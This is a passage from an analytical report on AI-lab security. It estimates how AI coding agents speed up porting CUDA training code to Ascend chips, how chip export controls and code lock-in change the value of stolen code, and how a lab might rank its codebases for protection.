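On Nvidia chips, the specialized agents used about 5 million tokens for each operator they got right. The whole study used 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, and at that rate each correct operator cost roughly $7. Claude Code needed 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens on the other platforms, but even at $14 each, a thousand kernels would cost only $14,000.

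The kernels that large language models need are harder for AI agents to write. Zang and colleagues also tested 50 operators from vLLM, a program for running trained models, on Nvidia chips only. Four of the stronger combinations all failed on 13 of the 50, including operators for attention and for mixture-of-experts models. The agents were given a description of what each operator should do, but not its CUDA source code. A thief would have that code, which should make the task easier.

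None of the named platforms is an Ascend, and AI models find it harder to write code for Ascend chips because they have seen so little of it. *AgenticCANN* (2026) describes the amount of public code in Ascend C, Huawei's language for writing kernels, as negligible. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CANNBot-CAKE*, cite tests in which models given one attempt to write a kernel succeeded 44 to 53 percent of the time in CUDA and at most 2.1 percent in Ascend C. An Ascend operator also needs two parts that fit together, the kernel and a program on the ordinary processor that divides up the data.

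Researchers have largely closed this gap by giving the models more help. In *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a model planned each kernel in a simplified language, using examples written by experts, and then translated the plan into Ascend C in up to four steps. The system compiled the code after each step and returned any errors to the model. Of 52 kernels for the Ascend 910B2, 98.1 percent compiled and 90.4 percent gave correct results. Claude Sonnet 4, writing Ascend C directly, had scored 13 percent on the same benchmark.

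The results for speed were weaker, with only 46.2 percent of the kernels matching or beating PyTorch. None of the kernels for sums and similar reductions reached 80 percent of PyTorch's speed. The test also left out matrix multiplication, which took 56 percent of the computing time in ForgeTrain's profile of a small model on H100s. A high success rate on the other operators may therefore mean little for the speed of a whole training run.

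Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, included those harder operators. The authors work at Huawei, and their benchmark has 53 operators with 1,060 public test cases, from simple functions to sparse attention. It gives each kernel a speed score of

(B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L)),

where T is the kernel's running time, B is the time of the existing Ascend version and L is the shortest time the hardware could allow. If the existing version takes 3 milliseconds, the limit is 1 and the new kernel takes 2, the score is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. Matching the existing version gives 0.5. An operator earns up to 20 points for compiling, 30 for correct results and 50 for speed, so correct kernels that only match the existing ones score 75.

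Gao and colleagues report no agent results, but others have since used the benchmark. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) compares CUDA-Agent, which researchers built for Nvidia chips, with KOPE, which collects lessons from its own attempts on the Ascend. With the model GLM-5.2, CUDA-Agent passed 156 of the 1,060 cases and KOPE passed 897. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they passed 96 and 783. Both agents used the same models, so the difference came from how the agents worked.

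In October 2026 Pan and colleagues reported that their system passed all 1,060 public cases and 98.3 percent of 4,240 hidden ones on an Ascend 950PR. Its kernels were on average 1.33 times as fast as the baseline, and its mean score was 78.6. These figures combine the best result for each operator, so a single run would do worse. Largely the same Huawei team also wrote both the system and the benchmark. Still, agents had gone from failing at almost every Ascend kernel to passing nearly all of a broad test.

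One of the system's kernels needed much more work after it first ran. The agent took 20 rounds and 1,037 calls to a language model to nearly halve the running time, which was still about 13 times the theoretical minimum. The agent had tuned the kernel on a 910B2, and when the team first submitted it for official testing on a 910C, it failed 12 of 20 cases because the two parts of the operator used inconsistent memory layouts. Ascend code can evidently depend on one generation of chip, much as Nvidia kernels do.

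### Why the results differ

The agents' success rates range from 9 percent to nearly 100 percent, mainly because they were given different tasks and different help. ForgeTrain's agent wrote a whole framework rather than a single kernel, but a framework can call kernels that other people have already written. The agent also had a working version on the same chip to copy. The agents that Zang and colleagues tested could check their answers against existing operators but could not see the operators' code.

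Knowledge of the chip seems to matter at least as much. Using the same model, KOPE passed more than five times as many cases as CUDA-Agent. Pan and colleagues also describe an experiment from *AgenticCANN* in which adding expert knowledge raised the success rate on simple element-by-element kernels from 57 to 86 percent. More of this knowledge is becoming public. The Ascend tools that DeepSeek and Huawei released in autumn 2026 support TileLang, a language for writing kernels (Uko, 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*).

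KernelGenBench also stopped its agents after 30 minutes per operator, while ForgeTrain ran for days. Many useful changes to a kernel slow it down until a second change is made, so a short limit favors small repairs.

Finally, models have improved since these tests. KernelGenBench used Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.0 and two weaker models. ForgeTrain used Opus 5 for the H100 results in the table. For the longer tests on Ascend, it used Opus 4.6 for one framework and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, for the other. Sun and colleagues used Opus 5.5, and stronger models have appeared since. The best agents available in December 2026 would therefore probably have higher success rates than those published. Chinese models matter more for theft, because a thief would hardly want to send stolen code to an American AI company. The GLM-5.2 framework was 8 percent faster than its PyTorch reference,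 so a Chinese lab could already do some of this work with a model it runs itself.

### A shorter estimate for porting

Engineers in China have needed roughly one to six months to port a large codebase to Ascends. Agents should shorten this, but the estimate already includes some of the time saved, since engineers were using AI tools in 2026 too. The Shenzhen team that post-trained V4 Pro, for example, used an agent named AuraKernel to tune its kernels. The team's paper, *SLAI T-Rex*, explains that a kernel for real training must handle the memory limits and data layouts of the whole run, which tests of isolated kernels leave out.

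A team with strong agents, engineers who know Ascend chips and a public Ascend framework to start from might need two weeks to three months to move its code, but this is a guess, and nobody has measured it for a large model. Agents save the most time on writing code and the least on long test runs, which take as many days as before and are the surest way to find silent errors. A team that skipped these runs could finish sooner but end up with a worse model.

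Some people in the industry expect much more. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Business Insider report, quotes the founder of the startup Infinity as saying its agents rebuilt CUDA-like software for another company's chips in ten hours. The article gives no test results or speeds. Another founder quoted in it, Xu Bing, points out that people still have to check and optimize what the agents write.

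Agents may also reduce how much speed a lab loses by leaving Nvidia, though they make Nvidia code faster too. ForgeTrain allows a rough comparison because it built a framework for MiniCPM5 1B on both the Ascend and the H100. Before the agent's work, the Ascend's MFU was 83 percent of the H100's (40.2 against 48.5). Afterward it was 91 percent (46.4 against 50.8), so the loss fell by about half, from 17 to 9 percent. This was a small model on two chips, where communication takes little time, so a large cluster would probably still lose more. Nvidia also uses coding agents to speed up its work on CUDA, one of its vice presidents told Business Insider.

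### Weaker protection for less valuable code

Lock-in protects a lab's code less when AI tools make the code easier to port. If moving a stolen codebase takes weeks instead of half a year, the thief can use it while more of its techniques are still new. The thief can't question the original programmers, but agents can partly replace them by reading the whole repository, suggesting what a strange setting is for and testing the idea. A lab that relies on its CUDA code being useless in China therefore becomes less protected with each new model.

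The same agents make stolen framework code less valuable, because a rival can use them to build its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab's private framework reaches an MFU of 48 percent and the best public one reaches 40. Stealing the private framework would then make the rival's training 20 percent faster. If an agent had already brought the rival's own framework up to 46 percent, the stolen one would make training only about 4 percent faster. ForgeTrain started from public frameworks and public models, so this kind of improvement doesn't depend on stolen code.

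But agents could also make more use of stolen code than people could. ForgeTrain needs a trusted reference, and a framework that has trained a leading model on thousands of chips would be a better reference than any public one. It would show, for instance, how to recover from failures that never occur on 32 chips. ForgeTrain's agent also consults notes on which optimizations tend to work and which are worth pursuing even when the first steps make the code slower. A lab's repository contains similar lessons in its history of accepted and abandoned changes, and many of them would still be useful after the kernels were out of date.

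For ordinary framework code and common kernels, the fall in value is probably the larger effect. A rival with good agents would gain little by stealing code it could build in a few days and adapt to its own chips from the start. Easier porting mostly helps the thief when the stolen code is a private kernel for an unusual operation, because agents still fail at some of these and have no public version to copy. The value of the training recipe changes least, because ForgeTrain took the model and its settings as given. A rival that used it to build an excellent framework would still have to find a good data mixture and learning rate.

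## Working out what stolen code adds, and whether chip controls change it

How much a rival gains from stolen code depends on how many chips it has, who made them, and how much of the code's value carries over to other kinds of chips. A short formula combining these factors is only illustrative, and its inputs are rough, but it shows which factors determine whether chip controls and code security reinforce each other.

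### The formula

Suppose a rival has N units of Nvidia compute and D units of other compute, measured by the work they do with the rival's present code. (An Ascend that does three-quarters of the work of an H100 counts as three-quarters of a unit.) Five numbers describe the stolen code:

- **p** is the factor by which its portable insights multiply the work of any chip.
- **h** is the factor by which its hardware-specific tuning multiplies the work of Nvidia chips.
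- **t** is the number of months the rival needs to port it to the other chips.
- **T** is its shelf life in months.
- **r** is the share of the tuning gain that porting recovers on the other chips.

Averaged over the shelf life, the theft adds

N(ph − 1) + D(1 − t/T)(p(1 + r(h − 1)) − 1)

units of work. Each "− 1" removes the work that the chips were already doing. The factor 1 − t/T is the part of the shelf life left after porting.

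Two hypothetical thefts differ in how much of the stolen code's value is portable. Most of it is portable in the recipe theft (p = 3, h = 1.2), while most of it is tuning in the kernel theft (p = 1.2, h = 1.5). In both cases, porting is assumed to recover none of the tuning (r = 0).

| Work added to each unit | Nvidia | Other chips, instant porting | Other chips, porting takes half the shelf life |
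|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe theft | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Kernel theft | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With r = 0, the difference between an Nvidia unit and a non-Nvidia unit is p(h − 1) + (t/T)(p − 1). The first term is the loss from missing tuning, and the second is the loss from delay. If porting takes half the shelf life, both thefts lose 0.6 to missing tuning, but the recipe theft loses 1.0 to delay and the kernel theft only 0.1. Faster porting would remove most of lock-in's effect on a stolen recipe but very little of its effect on stolen kernels.

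### Where the inputs come from

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain, so a p of 3 is about one year of progress. A rival exactly a year behind would gain that much if it stole everything it lacked. Published estimates of the yearly gain differ by an order of magnitude, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses about ten times for all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

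Someone who steals training code might get only a small part of this progress, because much of it comes from data. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period (1.51 times a year), and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient (1.24 times a year). A p of 1.2 therefore matches about a year of progress in recipes alone. A thief could capture some of the gains from data by stealing the programs that filter it, but would still have to run them on a large collection of text.

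These results may understate what recipes are worth to a large lab. The researchers used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, and they suggest that better recipes helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible. They also expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models.

The gain from tuning is easier to bound. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a kernel running at 50 percent efficiency can at most double in speed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, guesses that tuning can make a hasty first version of training code 20 times as fast, and that perhaps a threefold gain is still available many months later. Its author admits having no experience training language models. A competent rival would start with public kernels, so its gain should be much smaller. The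 agents that He and colleagues tested beat Nvidia's public framework by 5 to 18 percent on H100s, so an h of 1.2 is near the top of what a better framework might add.

An h of 1.5 would require a private advance as useful as FlashAttention. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found that FlashAttention cut the training time of one small model from 484 to 320 minutes, a factor of 1.51. For a smaller model, the factor was 1.27.

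The delay depends on both porting time and shelf life. Earlier estimates put porting at anything from two weeks with strong AI agents to six months without them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some insights stay valuable for only weeks and others for years. For the recipe theft, each unit of other compute would gain:

| Porting time | 6-month shelf life | 12-month shelf life | 24-month shelf life |
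|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Three months | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Six months | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The formula exaggerates lock-in in one respect, because it has the rival port all the stolen code before using any of it. A rival that already trains on Ascend chips can use the portable insights almost immediately and needs to port only the kernels.

Setting r to zero also exaggerates it. If engineers or agents recovered half the tuning, each of the other units would gain 2.3 from the recipe theft and 0.5 from the kernel theft with instant porting. The recipe figure barely changes, but the kernel figure more than doubles.

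### Removing chips and replacing them

Chip controls reduce the value of theft even without lock-in, because a good recipe multiplies whatever compute its owner has. If stolen code immediately worked equally well on every chip, stealing the recipe would add 260 units of work for a rival with 100 units of compute and 156 for a rival with 60.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes a similar point about progress in general. Better methods let more developers reach a given level of performance (the "access effect") and raise the performance of developers who could already reach it (the "performance effect"). If everyone gets the same improvement, those with the most compute stay ahead.

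Lock-in doesn't change how much a rival loses with each Nvidia chip. In the recipe theft, each unit removed reduces the gain from the stolen code by 2.6 units, whether or not the code would also have run on an Ascend chip. Lock-in matters for the chips that remain and for any that replace the lost ones.

The effect of lock-in is clearest when the lost chips are replaced. If a rival has 100 Nvidia units, loses 40 to controls and replaces them with 40 from Huawei, its total compute doesn't change. Without lock-in, the recipe theft is still worth 260. If porting takes half the shelf life, the theft is worth 196, because the 60 Nvidia units gain 2.6 each and the 40 Huawei units gain 1.0 each. The value of the kernel theft falls from 80 to 52. Lock-in alone causes these reductions of 25 and 35 percent.

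### Gains that grow with scale

So far p has been the same for every rival, but some techniques help more in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed techniques from a small modern model, one at a time and together, and measured how much extra compute it needed. The techniques they tested together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

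They then compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to about 10²² operations, which they took as the usual training budget of a notable model in 2023, and got a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a correction in how labs divide compute between larger models and more data, added a factor of 3.7 and also matters more at large scale. All the other changes they counted contributed only a factor of 2.6.

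If a stolen insight multiplies the work a rival gets from its compute by more at larger scale, chip controls reduce the insight's value in two ways. They leave the rival with less compute, and they lower the multiplier. Suppose a rival has 100 units of compute and the insight triples the work those units do, a gain of 200. Controls then halve the rival's compute, and the multiplier falls to 2.5 at the smaller scale, so the gain is only 75. If the multiplier had stayed at 3, the gain would have been 100.

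Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, not shelf life. A rival with T = 10 and A = 5 has a capability of 50. Stealing algorithms with A = 20 raises it only to 100, because the rival has too little compute to use them fully. If the rival's T were 5, the theft would add nothing.

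They also suggest why American secrets might fit this pattern. Labs that keep buying more chips have an incentive to look for methods that work well with more chips. A lab short of compute would look for different methods, so stolen code might not suit its needs.

This supports the reinforcement claim but not the lock-in claim, since the extra effect depends on how much compute the rival has, not on who made its chips. The evidence is also thin at the relevant scale. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Even for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, a 30-fold increase in compute raised the gain only about fourfold, from 6.3 to 26. At that rate, halving a rival's compute would lower a p of 3 to about 2.2. For most techniques, the gain showed no such trend with compute.

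Sanderson and colleagues separate advances that need large amounts of compute from those that help at every scale. They class the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent, and estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts models by a factor of 7 to 11. Their compute-independent examples include rotary position embeddings, which give the model each word's position, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range. They estimate that each of these cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7. They conclude that hardware controls can't stop all progress, though the largest advances tend to need large amounts of compute.

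Their experimental results only partly match these labels. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together multiplied efficiency by 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. Two techniques from the compute-dependent group did worse than the baseline in the smaller model and almost matched it in the larger one.

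If some insights help small training runs more, chip controls do less to reduce what a rival gains by stealing them. For example, if halving a rival's compute raises p from 3 to 4, the gain falls from 200 to 150, a smaller drop than with a constant p. But both test models were tiny, and the researchers stopped training them long before they had finished learning, so the result is weak evidence about a company with thousands of chips.

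A technique can depend on the chip without depending on scale, or the reverse. FlashAttention helps models of many sizes, so Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-independent. But its speed depends on the chip, so it belongs in h in the formula. A method for balancing experts might need a very large training run and still work on any maker's chips.

### Four rivals

The table applies the formula to four imaginary rivals with 100 units each. In this example, porting takes half the shelf life and recovers no tuning. Controls halve the supply of Nvidia chips to the two Chinese owners and cut off the renter. Since the rules don't confiscate chips, "with controls" describes the stock a rival would have after years of missed purchases.

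| Rival | Nvidia units | Other units | Recipe theft, without → with controls | Kernel theft, without → with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company with mostly Nvidia chips | 80 | 20 | 228 → 124 | 66 → 34 |
| Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips | 80 | 20 | 228 → 20 | 66 → 2 |
| Chinese company with mostly Ascends | 20 | 80 | 132 → 106 | 24 → 16 |
| Western competitor | 100 | 0 | 260 → 260 | 80 → 80 |

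For the company with mostly Nvidia chips, controls remove 46 percent of the value of stealing the recipe. Without lock-in they would have removed 40 percent, so most of the effect comes from having fewer chips. The company's gain from stolen kernels may also be smaller than the table shows, because many Chinese companies own older Nvidia chips that may not run an American lab's newest kernels.

Losing access to rented chips has the largest effect, but only on unfinished work. A company keeps any model it finishes training before its provider loses the right to rent to it. While it still has access, the renter may be the best placed of the three Chinese companies to use stolen kernels, because it can rent chips of the same generation as the lab's.

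Lock-in makes the greatest proportional difference for the company with mostly Ascend chips. With it, controls remove 20 percent of the value of the recipe theft and 33 percent of the value of the kernel theft, compared with 10 percent for each without it. This company gains little from stolen kernels, but the recipe theft still adds 106 units of work after controls have halved its small stock of Nvidia chips. Only code security could prevent most of that gain.

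Chip controls don't affect the Western competitor, which can buy the same Nvidia chips as the victim and use the code at once. If it trains on Google or Amazon chips instead, it might need to port the code first. A lab that worries mainly about such a competitor has to rely on its own security and on trade secret law.

### Cases in which the protections don't reinforce each other

The formula measures gains in chips, but other measures can give a different answer. Cunningham and colleagues observe that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, rise roughly in proportion to the natural logarithm of training compute, at about 6.5 points per unit. If better methods have the same effect as more compute, tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7.1 points, whether a lab has 10,000 chips or 100,000.

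On this measure, having fewer chips no longer reduces the benefit of stolen code, but lock-in still does. In the recipe theft, a company that trains on Nvidia chips would gain 8.3 points. One that trains on Ascend chips would gain nothing until it had ported the code, and 7.1 points afterward. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

Chip controls and code security can be substitutes if a government cares more about a particular danger, such as a model that can help design a biological weapon, than about average performance. Suppose such a model needs 200 units of work. A rival's chips can do 100 units, or 60 under controls, and stolen code would triple what they can do. The rival can reach 200 only if it keeps all its chips and gets the code, so either protection is enough alone.

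Now suppose that better public methods lower the requirement to 80 units. The rival can build the model with 100 units and no theft. If chip controls limit it to 60 units, it needs the stolen code, so stopping it takes both controls and code security. Once the requirement falls below 60, the rival can build the model even with both in place. The access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe moves a given capability through these stages as public methods improve.

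The formula also leaves out several things that could make a theft worth less. The gains from different techniques may overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate effects of a set of improvements and expected training to become 21.7 times as efficient, but the improvements together made it only 7.9 times as efficient. A rival that adds stolen techniques to its own good recipe may likewise gain less than expected. It may also lack the data or engineers to use the techniques, or be unable to use all its chips in one training run.

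### Controls and the move away from CUDA

Chip controls may weaken lock-in by giving Chinese companies a reason to leave CUDA. The objections to the reinforcement claim so far have assumed that lock-in is fixed. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, which the think tank CNAS excerpted in September 2025, argues that export controls have damaged American chipmakers' reputation in China as trusted suppliers. Chinese developers are responding by adapting their software to domestic chips, and Huawei is investing in technology to make CUDA work on chips from other makers.

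In the formula, this experience lowers t and raises r. Suppose controls halve the number of Nvidia chips at the company with mostly Ascends, but also push it to improve its software until porting takes a quarter of the shelf life. Its 10 remaining Nvidia units gain 26 and its 80 other units gain 120, so the recipe theft is now worth 146 units to it, up from 132 before the controls.

The same improvement matters less to the company with mostly Nvidia chips. Its gain rises from 124 to 134 but stays far below the 228 it would have had without controls. So controls are most likely to backfire, in this narrow sense, when rivals already depend on Chinese chips.

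This objection works only if controls cause the faster porting. Just Security argues that Beijing has a well-funded strategy to replace American chips and would pursue it even if it could buy them. China has already discouraged the use of some American chips through energy-efficiency rules and security warnings. AI coding agents would also shorten porting times even without controls. Still, Chinese labs with access to Nvidia chips have tended to keep training on them, so scarcity probably does speed up the move away from Nvidia, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

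### Scarcity and the motive to steal

A company that can't buy enough chips has a stronger reason to want code that makes better use of the chips it has. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

An example with invented prices shows why chip controls may not reduce the temptation to steal code. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on chips at $20,000 each. It gets 50,000 chips, and stolen code that triples the work they do is like having 100,000 more, which would cost $2 billion. If controls triple the price to $60,000, the same budget buys only 16,667 chips. The stolen code is then like having 33,333 more, which would also cost $2 billion. The theft adds a third as much computing power as it would without controls, but it is worth the same amount of money.

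Controls might even raise p by slowing the rival's own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A company with few chips has to skip many such experiments, and stolen code would give it the results of another company's. Gundlach and colleagues add that a technique that helps greatly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a lab without large clusters might never discover it.

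But the same shortage can stop a thief from using what it steals. A technique that needs a very large training run is of little use to a company without enough chips for one. The companies with the most to gain have enough chips for one large run but too few to repeat the research behind it. Several of China's biggest developers may fit that description.

The scarcity argument convincingly explains the motive for theft. Chip controls can reduce the computing power a thief gains from stolen code without making the thief any less eager to steal it, so a lab can't relax its security just because its rivals are short of chips.

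### Selling chips to preserve dependence

Some American officials see lock-in as a reason to sell chips to China rather than restrict them, arguing that enough sales would keep Chinese developers on CUDA. Just Security traces the argument to the August 2025 debate over Nvidia's H20, when supporters of sales wanted to keep Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack."

The case for selling Nvidia chips to China has some merit. Engineers who learn CUDA have less reason to improve a competitor's tools, and money that Chinese companies spend on Nvidia chips supports American research instead of Huawei's. According to AI Frontiers, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned that Huawei chips and DeepSeek models would spread through developing countries if American technology was harder to get. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, compared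 the situation with 5G, where Huawei had won customers because the United States offered no complete alternative.

AI Frontiers rejects the comparison because a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment also has to use Huawei's software, while anyone who buys an Nvidia chip can train any model on it. Of 103 Chinese models released in 2024, developers had trained 100 on American hardware, so depending on American chips hadn't made them depend on American models. The article adds that Huawei couldn't meet demand even in China and wasn't yet exporting its AI chips.

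Just Security compares a chip to a generator, which its maker can't control after the sale, whereas a power company can cut off its customers. The article also argues that dependence on CUDA doesn't last, because Google moved its training to its own TPUs and Anthropic moved most of its work to Amazon's and Google's chips. These examples apply less well to Chinese labs, because Google and Anthropic could move to advanced chips in large supply, while Chinese companies have weaker chips and too few of them.

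Opposing sales on these grounds is in tension with counting on lock-in to protect American code. If CUDA is easy to leave, selling chips creates little dependence, but a thief can also move stolen code without much trouble. If CUDA is hard to leave, stolen code is less useful on Ascend chips, but sales may also keep Chinese engineers on CUDA, as supporters of sales hope.

Even with strong lock-in, Nvidia sales make stolen code more useful. If the United States sells 40 Nvidia units to the company with mostly Ascends, the value of the recipe theft rises from 132 to 236. If the company buys 40 fewer Ascend units as a result, the value is still 196. For the sale to leave the value unchanged, each Nvidia unit would have to displace 2.6 units of Chinese compute in the recipe theft and 8 in the kernel theft.

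A supporter of chip sales could reply that a rival's dependence gives the United States leverage later, when it can threaten to stop selling. Stopping sales could slow the growth of the rival's computing power, but the rival would keep every chip it had already bought. A rival that expected the threat would also have reason to stockpile chips.

AI Frontiers prefers renting out chips in American data centers to selling them. Providers could check customers, monitor for forbidden training runs and withdraw access, which gives the United States lasting control that a sale doesn't. But a renter can run stolen Nvidia code as well as an owner can, unless the provider finds out.

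### Aschenbrenner's case for putting secrets first

Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness in 2024 that algorithmic secrets would soon matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times as large. He supported chip controls, but thought that labs were leaking these secrets and that protecting them was a much bigger issue than the controls.

He assumed that better algorithms improve efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times, so two years of progress are worth a factor of 10 and four years a factor of 100. Leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, so he expected American labs to get years ahead if they could keep their secrets.

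He also expected developers to run out of useful internet text, a limit he called the data wall. He thought more compute wouldn't get them past it but a new method might, such as reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Tadepalli's model of automated AI research offers some theoretical support for treating such discoveries separately. In that model, running more copies of an AI can't make up indefinitely for tasks it can't do at all. If a secret gives models a new ability, no number of extra chips would fully substitute for it, and the formula's p would understate the secret's value.

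If Aschenbrenner is right and p is 10, with h still at 1.2, each Nvidia unit gains 11. Each other unit gains 9 if porting is instant and 4.5 if it takes half the shelf life. A company with only Ascend chips would then gain more from this theft than a company with only Nvidia chips gains from the recipe theft. Lock-in would still delay the thief, but losing the tuning would make little difference.

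Evidence since 2024 makes a p of 10 look high for most code thefts. Much progress comes from data, which a thief may not get, and some of the largest gains need a lot of compute. A breakthrough may also stay secret for less time than Aschenbrenner expected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute.

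A short shelf life reduces the value of any theft and makes lock-in more important. If rivals would discover a method on their own in four months and porting takes three, a thief with Ascend chips has one month to benefit. For p = 10, that thief's average gain per unit over the four months falls from 9 to 2.25, while a thief with Nvidia chips still gains 11.

Aschenbrenner also thought that China might be able to build larger clusters than the United States because it can add electricity generation more easily. Huawei's shortage of memory makes that unlikely in the next few years. If China did build them, most of the new chips would probably be Chinese, and controls on Nvidia chips would do little to limit the value of a portable secret.

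## Ranking a lab's codebases for protection

Strict security slows research because it limits who can read what, where people work and which tools they use. A lab therefore has to decide which code to guard most heavily, and that depends on which rival it is guarding against. A company about to lose its rented Nvidia chips would want different code from one that can buy as many as it likes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave this decision to each lab. A security team could make it in six steps:

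1. List the codebases. Count settings, experiment logs and design documents as part of the code they explain.
2. Name the likely thieves and the companies they might supply. Estimate how many units of Nvidia compute (N) and other compute (D) each has.
3. Record each codebase's portable gain (the extra work any chip would do with it) and its hardware-specific gain, noting which chips get the latter.
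4. Estimate the porting time (t) and the shelf life (T) in months.
5. Score each codebase for each rival, and rank the scores.
6. Repeat the scoring with a looser and a tighter chip supply.

The score is

N × T × a + D × (T − t) × b,

where a is the total gain on Nvidia chips and b is the total gain on the others. It is the earlier formula for what a theft adds, multiplied by the shelf life so that longer-lasting secrets count for more. The result is in unit-months, each equal to one extra unit of compute for a month. If porting takes longer than the shelf life, the second term is zero.

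The team should measure each gain against what the rival already has. For a kernel, engineers can swap in the best public version and time a training run. For a training setting, researchers can train one small model with the lab's value and another with a published value.

### Five codebases at an invented lab

Suppose a lab records these estimates:

| Codebase | Portable gain | Hardware-specific gain | Porting time | Shelf life |
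|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia kernels | 2% | 20% on Nvidia chips | 3 months | 12 months |
| Cluster communication and scheduling | 4% | 8% on Nvidia chips | 4 months | 18 months |
| Training framework | 4% | 4% on Nvidia chips | 2 months | 12 months |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning code, with settings and logs | 30% | None | 1 month | 12 months |
| Backends for non-Nvidia chips | 2% | 12% on other chips | 3 months | 12 months |

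A backend is the code that lets a framework run on one make of chip. This lab has backends for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The 12 percent is its guess at what a rival would gain on Ascends after spending three months adapting these backends. The framework's gains are small because AI agents can already write good frameworks. The reinforcement learning code has no hardware-specific gain because the lab includes the kernels for generating answers in its count of Nvidia kernels.

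The lab worries about three rivals. The first is a Chinese company that rents 80 units of Nvidia compute and owns 20 units of Ascend compute. The second is a Chinese company with 20 Nvidia units and 80 Ascend units. The third is a Western competitor with 100 Nvidia units. For the first rival, the kernels score 80 × 12 × 0.22 + 20 × 9 × 0.02, or about 215.

With looser supply, both Chinese companies have twice their current Nvidia compute. With tighter supply, the renter loses all its Nvidia chips and the Ascend company loses half of its own. The table lists each Chinese company's scores for looser, current and tighter supply, in that order.

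| Codebase | Renter | Mostly Ascends | Western competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia kernels | 426 / 215 / 4 | 120 / 67 / 41 | 264 |
| Cluster code | 357 / 184 / 11 | 131 / 88 / 66 | 216 |
| Training framework | 162 / 85 / 8 | 70 / 51 / 42 | 96 |
| Post-training code, settings and logs | 642 / 354 / 66 | 408 / 336 / 300 | 360 |
| Non-Nvidia backends | 64 / 44 / 25 | 110 / 106 / 103 | 24 |

The post-training code ranks first in every case, and the framework is always fourth or last. The order of the other three depends on the rival's chips. For the renter, the kernels are second today and the backends are last, but the two would swap places if it lost its Nvidia chips. For the company with mostly Ascends, the backends are second today but would fall to fourth if it could double its Nvidia supply.

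A team should also check how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the order. If rivals would discover the post-training methods on their own within seven months, the kernels would rank first for the renter, but the post-training code would still rank first for the company with mostly Ascends. The renter's ranking therefore depends heavily on shelf life, which is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

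The score understates the risk from thieves with few chips, because it measures how much the code would help them with training, which is very little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that post-training methods are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a public model. If a method would help such a team build something dangerous, the lab should guard it heavily whatever its score.

### Nvidia code first or portable code first

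The lab could avoid this work by using one of two simpler rules. It could rank Nvidia-specific code first, because a rival with Nvidia chips can run it immediately, or rank portable code first, because no chip control limits who can use it.

The argument for guarding Nvidia code first is that many rivals could run it immediately after stealing it. Most of the computing power available to Chinese companies probably runs CUDA, and Western competitors can buy any Nvidia chip they want. A thief who can run the code immediately needs fewer engineers and leaves the lab less time to respond. This argument is weaker when a rival's chips are too old to run the lab's newest kernels.

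The case for guarding portable code first is that it stays useful to a rival whatever happens to the chip supply. It also runs on Nvidia chips, so portability doesn't make it less useful even to a rival that owns only Nvidia hardware. Guarding portable code first also helps against a thief who sells the code, since the lab can't know which chips the buyer will have.

The score shows when each rule gives the right answer. Compare Nvidia-only code that adds a gain k with portable code that adds a gain q, and suppose both have the same shelf life. The Nvidia code scores higher when

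k ÷ q > 1 + (D ÷ N) × (1 − t/T),

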